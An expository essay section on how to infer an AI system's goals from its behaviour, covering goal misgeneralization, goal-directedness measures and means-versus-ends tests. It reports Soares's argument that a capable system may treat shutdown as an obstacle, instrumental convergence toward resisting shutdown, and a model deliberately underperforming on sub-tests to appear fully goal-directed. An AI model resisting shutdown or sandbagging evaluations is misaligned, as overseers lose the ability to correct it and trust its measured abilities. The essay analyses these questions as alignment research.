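The 2024 theorem also does not cover environments with a very unusual balance of probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the model may miss weak causal connections. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, makes this extension.

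Richens and colleagues found that their method could work even when its assumptions about the agent were false. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula didn't guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. They were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

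They also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no such model. Its choices can be optimal even if we can't infer anything about the probabilities from them.

### How much the theorems prove about steering

The two theorems don't show that anything that steers well must have a world model. The 2025 theorem applies only to agents that take on whatever goal we give them, so it doesn't cover an agent with a single goal, however well it steers. The 2024 theorem does cover an agent with a single goal, but only if the agent succeeds after every one of a vast range of changes. A thermostat works on cold nights but fails when someone puts a lamp next to it, so the theorem gives us no reason to think it has a model of the house.

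Richens and colleagues also use "contain" in a weak sense. They prove that the agent's policy determines a world model, but they note that the agent may not use that model to plan. The enormous list of ready-made responses that cognitive scientists would not credit with a goal would contain a world model in this sense, since anyone could work out the probabilities from its responses to the two-button tasks.

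*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state, provided that they fall short of the best possible chance of success by less than half. The proof also shows how little steering the test goals require. After the robot presses a button, it can wander at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually come across the door and push it often enough. It only needs to know which button gives it the better chance of success. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry. The theorem therefore seems to concern what an agent can predict more than how well it gets things done.

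*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi 2026) assumes only good average performance, which matters because real agents are good at some tasks and bad at others. Its argument starts from a bet on one of two options. If the better option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that succeeds 68% of the time overall must be choosing the worse option one time in five. An agent that does well across many such bets can't make many wrong predictions. When it can't see the whole state, it must also remember enough to tell apart histories that call for clearly different bets. But Nayebi emphasises that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test. For example, a delivery robot with a perfect record may not know whether doors lock at night if its deliveries have never depended on it.

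### Are long tasks and wanting the same thing?

An agent that can achieve any goal we give it has shown that it knows a lot about its environment, but not that it has a goal of its own. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argues that ability and wanting are much harder to separate than this distinction suggests.

Some people noticed that language models didn't seem to want much and thought that earlier worries about AI agents had been mistaken. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two facts were "more-or-less the same fact". Any long project runs into problems that nobody foresaw, because the world is large and mostly out of sight. A system that switched to a new target after each problem would never finish. To succeed, a system has to notice what has gone wrong, find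 a way round it and return to the original target, which is what Soares means by wanting.

If a project runs into 100 obstacles and the system has a 95% chance of getting back on course after each one, it completes the project 0.6% of the time. If that chance rises to 99%, it completes the project 37% of the time.

The system can't avoid this by planning everything in advance. If each of 30 days could go in ten importantly different ways, a complete plan would need 10³⁰ branches. Soares has compared a reasoner to a compressed plan, because the instruction "look at the results and think again" replaces all the branches that never come up.

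He admits that his claim seems almost tautological to him. On the behavioural account it nearly is, at least for the task's outcome while the task lasts. But he adds two claims that are not tautological: the outcome a system steers towards may differ from the one its developers trained it to produce, and a system that is good at removing obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

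Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a system could be good at answering "which action would lead to the most X?" without wanting X. It may answer the same question about Y just as well. He agreed that language models can already suggest ways around obstacles to a target someone gives them, but he thought arguments about AI risk need a stronger kind of wanting.

Others in the discussion pointed out that you can ask the question again after every surprise, so nobody needs the plan with 10³⁰ branches. For example, developers might train an AI for a six-month project by having people rate each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. The project might succeed even if the AI cared only about the next rating. Similarly, many companies carry out ten-year plans with employees who mainly want to please their managers.

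A defender of Soares's position answered that a system that wants whatever it is instructed to want still wants something. Soares had written about wanting in general, not about hidden or uncontrollable wanting. Whether people will be able to see and choose what AI systems want is a separate question.

As with the chess program, the two sides have different tests in mind. Suppose someone asks an AI to book a wedding venue. As long as the request stands, the AI works around full calendars and unanswered emails, so it has the goal of booking a venue. If the tests include changing the request, it stops looking for a venue and starts the new task. The only outcome it brings about across all these tests is that people get what they ask for.

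That is a goal on the behavioural account, as Soares's defender says, but Christiano is right that it leads to different predictions. If the couple call off the wedding, an AI that wanted the venue for its own sake would treat the cancellation as an obstacle, while an AI that does what people ask would stop. We would expect both to succeed at the booking, so that success doesn't support Soares's warning about shutdown unless we also know how the AI responds when the request changes.

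A critical review of the post adds that an AI could have both kinds of goal. It might want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity, and it could put integrity first whenever the two conflicted, as people often do.

### Do more capable models fail more coherently?

AI systems are much better at long tasks than they were when Soares wrote in 2023. The evaluation organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which is about the longest its set of tasks can reliably measure.

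If Soares is right, these models should also steer more strongly, and on the assigned tasks they evidently do. But METR assigns the targets and counts how often the models succeed, so the results don't show whether a model would keep pursuing a target after someone withdrew it, which is what Soares and Christiano disagree about.

Failures provide another kind of evidence. A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, whereas one that loses its way should go wrong in many directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which is how far its average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its results differ from one another:

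*error = bias² + variance*

*error-incoherence = variance / error*

Suppose an archer's arrows land 3 cm to the left of the target on average, with a variance of 1 cm². Her error is 9 + 1 = 10 cm², and her error-incoherence is 0.1. A second archer's arrows land only 1 cm off on average, but with a variance of 9 cm². Her error is also 10 cm², but her error-incoherence is 0.9. Only the first archer's arrows are grouped tightly enough to look as if they were aimed at a different spot.

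Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer attempts were also more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain the result.

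The results for model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, but Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models seem to have learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

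Such results arise partly because small errors accumulate unless something corrects them. If a walker strays about a metre left or right at random with each step, she will typically be 10 metres off course after 100 steps. If she also corrects half of her deviation at every step, she will typically be about 1.2 metres off, however far she walks. Averaging several answers to a question also reduces variance, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini, but an agent can rarely undo its actions in the world and try again.

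They conclude that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this for tasks like those they tested, which had clear right answers and, in their judgement, no serious mismatch between what the developers wanted and what training rewarded. Where there is such a mismatch, they expect bias to dominate as models improve.

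High error-incoherence also doesn't mean weak steering. A model that completes 99 tasks out of 100 and fails unpredictably on the other one steers very reliably, but nearly all of its error is variance. So METR's figures and *The Hot Mess of AI* can both be right. Soares's argument is about how models succeed at long tasks, while error-incoherence describes only their failures.

Low error-incoherence is just as easy to misread, because a consistent mistake can come from a false belief or a wrong goal. Williams's drinker would pick up the same bottle every time because of his false belief, so his error would be entirely bias.

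## Telling a system's goal apart from its beliefs and abilities

Suppose a mouse can open only one of two closed boxes. One of them contains cheese, which is cheddar if it is in the left box and brie if it is in the right. The mouse opens the left box. It may like both cheeses equally and think there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the left. Or it may have no idea where the cheese is and like cheddar nine times as much as brie.

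To the mouse, each box is worth the chance that it holds the cheese, multiplied by the value of that cheese:

| | Chance of left | Value of cheddar | Value of brie | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident mouse | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cheddar-loving mouse | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

We can't tell the two mice apart by watching more choices of this kind. If we add a peanut as a third option, both mice ignore it when it's worth 0.5 and take it when it's worth 0.95. Even a mouse that gave the left box only a 10% chance would behave the same way if it liked cheddar 81 times as much as brie. As McGregor and colleagues note, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, we can infer preferences from choices only if we know the beliefs behind them, and beliefs only if we know the preferences.

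### Wanting to lose and being bad at it

So far we have assumed that the mouse picks the box that is worth more to it. But people often fail to do what is best by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, conclude that if we don't know how rational someone is, we can't infer her preferences from her behaviour, even if we prefer simple explanations.

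Suppose an observer knows a person's policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. The observer tries to split this policy into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, the rule that turns her wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit her if together they produce exactly her policy.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is trivial, since a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour anyway. So everything a chess grandmaster does is compatible with any of these explanations:

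- She wants to win and is very good at it.
- She wants to lose and is so bad at it that she plays a strong move every time.
- She wants nothing and moves the pieces by a fixed rule.
- She wants only to make exactly the moves she makes, like Shah's twitching robot.
- She wants to avoid making exactly those moves, and fails every time.

Watching more games won't help us choose among the five explanations, because they all predict every move. This is worse than the usual difficulty of inferring goals, where two goals lead to the same actions in the situations we have seen but different actions in others.

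Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last three on the list. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the grandmaster's play is a million bits long. Any program that produces a planner and reward function that explain her play can also reproduce it, once we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than a million bits. The last three aren't much longer than that, since each needs only the program for her play and a few extra lines. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't rule them out either.

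This proves that the silly explanations are close to the shortest possible, but not that they are shorter than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the sensible one is longer, because it would have to specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so a sensible explanation seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

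These arguments are weaker than the proof. An explanation can be very long and still be the shortest available, if wants and biases actually produce the behaviour. A similar argument would apply to physics, where a "law" that listed everything that ever happens would fit the evidence perfectly, but few people see this as a reason to stop looking for simple laws.

It is harder to rule out that a grandmaster who wins is trying to lose and choosing the worst moves for it. A program that does this is about as long as one that picks the best moves for winning, so simplicity hardly favours either explanation. The same is true of someone with many biases, because we can reverse the sign of her reward function and have the planner reverse it back without changing her behaviour.

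If we only want to predict the grandmaster's moves, it doesn't matter which explanation we use. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong similarly distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which we take to predict someone, from the stance we take to find out what someone wants and help her get it. An assistant who wrongly concluded that the grandmaster wanted to lose would sabotage her games. The explanations also lead to different predictions if her reasoning improves. If she wants to win, she will play even better, but if she wants to lose, she will start losing.

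### Assumptions that restore an answer

The behavioural account rules out the interpretation that the grandmaster wants to lose, because her play doesn't steer towards losing. In effect, it assumes that systems are reasonably good at getting what they want. It can therefore misdescribe the goals of anyone who makes consistent mistakes, like the man who mistook petrol for gin.

Economists often assume that people choose what they prefer, and so infer preferences directly from choices. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this an acceptable approximation in many cases. But it treats every mistake as something the person wanted, which implies that someone who misses a train she could have caught wanted to miss it.

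We can allow for mistakes, as MEG does, by assuming *noisy rationality*, which means that worse mistakes are rarer. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. But many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose a man sincerely wants to save money but gives in to temptation and spends it on nine paydays out of ten. The formula implies that he values spending log 9, or about 2.2 units, more than saving, and seeing more such paydays only makes us more confident in this wrong answer.

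Another approach is to include particular biases in the model. Owain Evans and colleagues have inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. If the man leaves his bank card at home on paydays and we allow for short-sightedness, we might correctly infer that he would rather save. However, we have to know which biases to include, and we will mistake any we leave out for preferences.

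People routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they could not have learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small number will be enough. But people don't share all of them. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The goals we attribute using such judgements therefore depend partly on who is judging.

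### Changing what the system believes

If we assume that a system is roughly competent, we can separate its goal from its beliefs by changing the beliefs. We can do this with the mice by putting cheddar in the left box and brie in the right one and leaving both open. The confident mouse no longer has a reason to prefer the left box, because both cheeses are worth 1 to it. The other mouse still goes left, because cheddar is worth 1.8 to it and brie only 0.2.

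We also need to check that the mouse has taken in what we showed it. If we leave both boxes open and put cheese only in the right one, both mice should go right. A mouse that still goes left may not have noticed the cheese, or may just have a habit of turning left, so we can't learn much about its taste in cheese from its choice in the first test.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and has to decide whether to call or fold. Only one possible hand of Bob's would beat hers. That hand is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, given the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, given his confidence, that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but combined with different beliefs, each gives her a reason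 to call.

To find out which is right, we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. When she knows his hand is weaker, she will call if she wants the money and fold if she wants him to win. This assumes that she understands the rules and isn't trying to do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about people in general, arguing that we have already made many normative assumptions by the time we interpret someone's behaviour.

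### Moving the coin

Changing a system's beliefs won't show which of two goals it has if both would still lead to the same action. Telling them apart takes a situation where they would lead to different actions, as a mild day separated the boiler's two outcomes.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so an agent that wanted the coin would have done as well as one that wanted to run right.

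They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system remains capable in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

Counting how often the agent got the coin would have been misleading, because an agent running right often bumps into the coin by accident. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent ran straight past coins, and its slightly higher score may just mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

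Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much more likely to go for the coin when they placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment and found that if the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it elsewhere in the level too.

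Besides "get the coin" and "run right", the agent might have been trying to reach the wall, since the coin was next to a wall in training. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept running. Yet the part of the system that estimates how well things are going gave its highest ratings to positions just before the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from those ratings would have predicted that it would stop there.

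In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It therefore followed colour more than shape, although its training had favoured neither.

A system that misses the coin in a test like this may have a different goal, or it may be unable to cope with the new level, and the test alone doesn't show which.

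Langosco and colleagues dealt with this using the comparison from *Agents and Devices*. They considered two policies that fail to reach the goal. The first goes to where the goal used to be, and the second has memorised one path and moves at random when it starts somewhere new. The method gave the first policy a 0.9999 probability of being an agent and the second 0.07, so it correctly attributed only the second failure to a lack of ability. Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires a low reward in the new conditions, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they don't formally define "low".

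For larger systems, this calculation quickly becomes impractical. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes two simpler checks. First, we test the system where the same actions serve both candidate goals, to check that it is capable. Then we test it where the two goals require different actions, and score it on both the suspected goal and the intended one. In CoinRun, we would check whether the agent reaches the end of the level when it misses the coin. The agents in that study did well on the first check, and on the second they kept enough of their abilities to pursue the suspected goal.

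### Correcting for ability

These checks can show that a system is capable enough to pursue a goal. They don't tell us how much of its capability it uses. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues propose a measure of this:

*goal-directedness = (actual performance − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)*

The baseline is the average score from random actions, and the ceiling is the average score the system would get if it made full use of its capabilities. If the baseline is 2, the ceiling is 10 and the system scores 6, its goal-directedness is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 0.5. A less capable system might also score 6, but if 6 is its ceiling, its goal-directedness is 1. A result above 1 would mean we had underestimated the system's capabilities.

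It is hard to work out how well a system could do a task with the abilities it has. To estimate this, Everitt and colleagues used tasks they could divide into parts, and tested each part separately. In a simulated world of blocks, they asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from a set of three, four or five. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%, so it needed several to get a good estimate. They also recorded the model's errors in a separate task where it only had to estimate the height of one block.

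They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always stacked the two blocks it thought were tallest. The average height of its towers was the ceiling. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8, 9 and 10 cm tall. Two blocks chosen at random have an average total height of 16.5 cm, and the tallest possible tower is 19 cm. If the model's estimates are good enough to identify the two tallest blocks every time, the ceiling is 19 cm. If the model's own towers average 18 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.6.

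In a second task, the models knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. In a third, they also had to build the towers, while the simulation replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes showed them irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Gemini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most didn't make full use of their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance.

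The clearest sign of slack was that every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build something afterwards than when it only had to estimate the height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

The goal-directedness scores also differed from ordinary performance. No model did the third task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly because they did about as well as their capabilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they built towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models in the full task.

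The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about them. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

One alternative explanation is that models do worse in long conversations. To test this, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the parts of the task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation wasn't the main problem.

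The measure doesn't show why a model falls short. The model might falsely believe that one measurement is enough. It might also have another goal, since developers often train models to give short answers and finish quickly. Everitt and colleagues measured only how strongly the models pursued the goal in the prompt. The ceiling is also unreliable if a model doesn't try its hardest on the separate parts. A model that deliberately did badly on them would lower its ceiling and could appear fully goal-directed.

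### Later models

These eight models are now well behind the best available, and nobody appears to have published the same score for their successors. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models, but these often made up the simulation's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult.

In their grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues used a more recent model, GPT-OSS-20B. They showed it the whole grid because even the most advanced language models they tried did badly when they could see only part of it. With a partial view, it would have been hard to tell a weak goal from poor navigation.

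In one set of grids, the model needed a key to open a door that blocked the way, and it succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. In another grid, where two routes to the goal were equally short and one passed over a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

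The model may have had some desire for keys, though usually not enough to go out of its way for one. Or it may have thought it would need the key later, since the prompt had explained what keys and doors do. We could test this by telling the model that there is no door and seeing whether it still goes for the key.

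## Telling ends from means by what a system does

When GPT-OSS-20B picked up a key to open a locked door, that action alone didn't show whether having the key was a goal in itself or only a means of getting through the door. Most steering is ambiguous in this way. A woman who sets out for the 8:10 train every morning, takes a detour when the road floods and runs when she is late is steering towards the train, but catching it may only be a means of getting somewhere else.

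### When the means looks like the goal

MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure, MEG, can't separate a means S from an end T when every connection between the system's choices and T runs through S. In that case, the best score for a utility function over S is at least as high as the best score for one over T. They call a means of this kind a *pseudo-terminal goal*.

The commuter meets the condition if, once we know whether she caught the train, nothing else about her morning helps us predict whether she gets to work on time. Suppose she is on time on 90% of the days when she catches the train and 20% of the days when she misses it. One utility function gives 1 for being on time and 0 for being late. Another mentions only the train, and gives 0.9 for catching it and 0.2 for missing it. The two functions have the same average however she behaves. If she catches the train on 80% of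 days, for example, both average 0.76.

MEG's predictions depend only on these averages, so the two functions lead to the same predictions. We can match any utility function over T in this way, by giving each value of S the average utility of what follows from it. Any prediction we can make from T we can therefore also make from S, so the best score for S is at least as high as the best score for T.

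A means can score higher than its end, though. When there was food behind two doors, the mouse always picked the same one, so by this measure the door looks more like the mouse's goal than the food does.

MacDermott and colleagues see an advantage in the theorem. An agent directed at next week must also look directed at tomorrow, so an observer doesn't have to wait long for evidence that it is steering. This evidence helps determine whether a system has goals, but not what its ultimate goals are.

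The condition fails when the system needs different means in different circumstances. One example is the mouse that can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right. Let S be the side it goes to and T be whether it gets the cheese. The cheese's position affects both the mouse's choice and whether going left gets it the cheese, so one connection between the choice and T bypasses S. A mouse that always gets the cheese goes left half the time. It scores 0.69 for the cheese but zero for the side, because a preference for one side predicts its moves no better than guessing. We can tell that going left is a means because the mouse goes left only when that gets it the cheese.

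The result depends on how we describe the means. If S is "going to the side with the cheese", the condition holds again, and S scores 0.69 too.

### Different ends, same means

Even when we know that something is a means, we may learn little about the end. Someone saving for a boat and someone saving for a house behave alike until they have enough money.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) summarises a well-known version of this point about AI, citing Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. A system can't achieve most goals once it is shut down, so staying on is useful for a wide range of them. In Stuart Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". This is usually called *instrumental convergence*.

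Behaviour that serves many different ends is easy to predict but hard to interpret. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI wants to stay on for its own sake, in which case it would certainly resist being switched off. If it wants something else, there is a 90% chance it would resist. Seeing it resist should raise the observer's estimate only from 10% to about 11%. If all the other possible ends make resistance equally likely, the observer also learns nothing about which of them the AI might have. People who need to switch the AI off face the same problem whatever its end is, but they would need to know the end to predict what it will do if it stays on.

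### Cutting the link

A more direct test is to change things so that the means no longer helps achieve the end, and see whether the system stops pursuing the means. If the commuter's office moves next door to her house, she should stop running for the 8:10 train. We can also remove the value of the end while the means still leads to it. If she retires, the train still goes to the office, but she should stop catching it because she no longer has any reason to be there.

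If she stops catching the train, catching it was probably a means to something the change affected. If she keeps catching it, there are at least four possible reasons.

| Why she might still catch the train | How to check |
|---|---|
| She doesn't know that the office has moved | See which address she gives to a visitor |
| The train serves another end, such as meeting a friend on board | Cut that link too |
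| Catching it is a habit | Change the timetable and see whether she looks up the new one |
| She likes the train for itself | See whether she still catches it after all the other checks |

The third check uses the behavioural account itself. She could leave home at ten to eight out of habit, but habit probably won't make her find another way to reach the train. If she does find one, she is steering towards the train.

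The second check is hard to complete for the means that instrumental convergence describes, such as money and staying switched on, because they serve so many ends that nobody could cut every link between them. The check works best for a means with only one or two uses.

### Spoiling the food

Psychologists have run a version of this test on rats for decades. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of whether they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in a second.

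Adams and Dickinson then gave one group of rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by injecting lithium chloride, which makes the rats ill after they eat. Finally, the rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the control group did.

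The control group matters because illness alone might make a rat less active or less hungry. Both groups had acquired aversions, which later tests confirmed were about equally strong. No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing now had a bad result. They had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produced this food, and that this food was bad. So the rats had been pressing, at least partly, to get the food.

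### Does practice change the result?

Later experiments by Adams and by Dickinson and colleagues suggested that the result depends on how much the rats have practised. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard finding that after moderate training rats press the lever less for food they no longer want, but after extensive training they keep pressing. This persistence doesn't make pressing an end. Psychologists call the practised press a habit, meaning that the lever and its surroundings trigger it directly.

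Animal experiments since then have given mixed results. Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, trained mice on two levers with two rewards and found that the mice no longer adjusted extensively practised actions when a reward lost its value. By contrast, *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats working for alcohol pressed much less if they had just drunk some, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. With practice, some rats became more sensitive to having just drunk alcohol and others less.

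Rats can also ignore a reward's loss of value early in training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, they ignored it after two or eight sessions but responded to it after sixteen. The details of the training matter too. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, where each trial began with the lever appearing, rats were sensitive to the loss after one session but soon became insensitive. A tester therefore can't tell from the amount of practice alone whether an animal is acting out of habit.

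The evidence in people is weaker. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people for either one or three days to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect, twice with Tricomi's task, and failed each time.

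In one of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had two practice trials with each signal, and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students so and watched whether they still pressed the pedal for that side. The group with more practice was no more likely to keep pressing it.

Two other teams also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reports another failure, with 107 students who worked for money instead of snacks. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect of practice as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans, but the claim about humans now seems far too confident.

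Weakening the link between people's responses and the rewards hasn't worked better. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports that this too failed to reveal habits after three days of training. People obviously have habits, so the problem may lie in the laboratory. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports a task that does produce habits, and attributes much of the earlier difficulty to short, concentrated training in unfamiliar surroundings.

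### When the system has not noticed

In the two other teams' replications of Tricomi's experiment, most people kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten too much of, even after only one day of training. Both teams took this as evidence that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat it straight away and could save it for later. They might also have thought that collecting more rewards meant doing well in the experiment, or have been bored.

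If so, the experimenters mistook deliberate pursuit for habit because they wrongly thought they had removed the end's value. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore turned one of their two rewards into a loss of money, and most participants adjusted their behaviour. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In the other teams' data, people also seemed more habitual when eating the snack had put them off it less. The researchers hadn't planned these last two analyses in advance, so these results are weaker evidence than the main one, but they fit the same explanation.

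Someone who doesn't know that a key press now costs money behaves just like someone who presses out of habit or enjoys pressing. So the tester needs separate evidence that the system has noticed the change. de Wit and colleagues asked the students to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure they had been that the signal for the disconnected wrist no longer meant a shock. A tester can offer a rat the spoiled food and see whether the rat refuses it. We could ask GPT-OSS-20B to list the obstacles between it and the exit before it moves. If it lists a door that isn't there, we can't tell from its picking up the key whether it wants keys.

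Even a system that has noticed the change may not be certain of it. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, point out that a rat may keep pressing for a while to find out whether the lever will go on producing nothing. They add that a rat can refuse the food before it has learned to dislike it fully, so aversions are often incomplete. A few presses after the change are therefore poor evidence that pressing is an end in itself for the rat.

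### What happens if an assistant gets it wrong

Mistaking a means for an end can do harm when someone acts on the mistake. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

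The usual way to train an AI on human preferences makes this mistake likely. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the training method assumes that they prefer whichever clip contains more reward. But people also care about what a clip will lead to. Marklund and colleagues model this by assuming that people judge each clip by its reward plus the *value* of the situation where it ends, meaning how much reward they expect to follow compared with the long-run average. They prove that, with unlimited data, the method learns the values and treats them as rewards if each comparison covers a single step from a shared starting point and the comparisons link all the situations. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of rewards and values.

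We can see how much harm this can do by turning their three-state example into a story about a climber. She waits in a valley for good weather, which comes on one day in 15 on average. Each day of waiting is worth 0 to her. The climb takes a day and is worth −1 because it is unpleasant. A day at the summit is worth 20, but then she has to return to the valley and wait again. Including the wait, a trip takes 17 days on average and is worth 19 in total, or about 1.12 a day.

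A day on the slope is worth −1 in itself, but it leads to the summit. The climb and the summit together bring her 19, about 16.8 more than she would average over two days. So the value of being on the slope is 16.8 relative to the valley, and by the same reasoning the value of being at the summit is 18.9. An assistant that mistakes these values for rewards will keep her on the slope forever, because by those values she gets 16.8 a day there and only about 2.1 a day from complete trips. She actually gets −1 a day on the slope, the worst average possible in this example.

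The confusion doesn't have to be complete. Marklund and colleagues describe a partial confusion as

*learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value*

where β is the degree of confusion. For this climber, any β above about 0.13 keeps her on the slope. If the summit is worth 1,000 and good weather comes once in 1,000 days, 0.002 is enough. They prove that however small β is, as long as it stays above some fixed level, a sufficiently valuable summit and sufficiently rare good weather will produce the same result.

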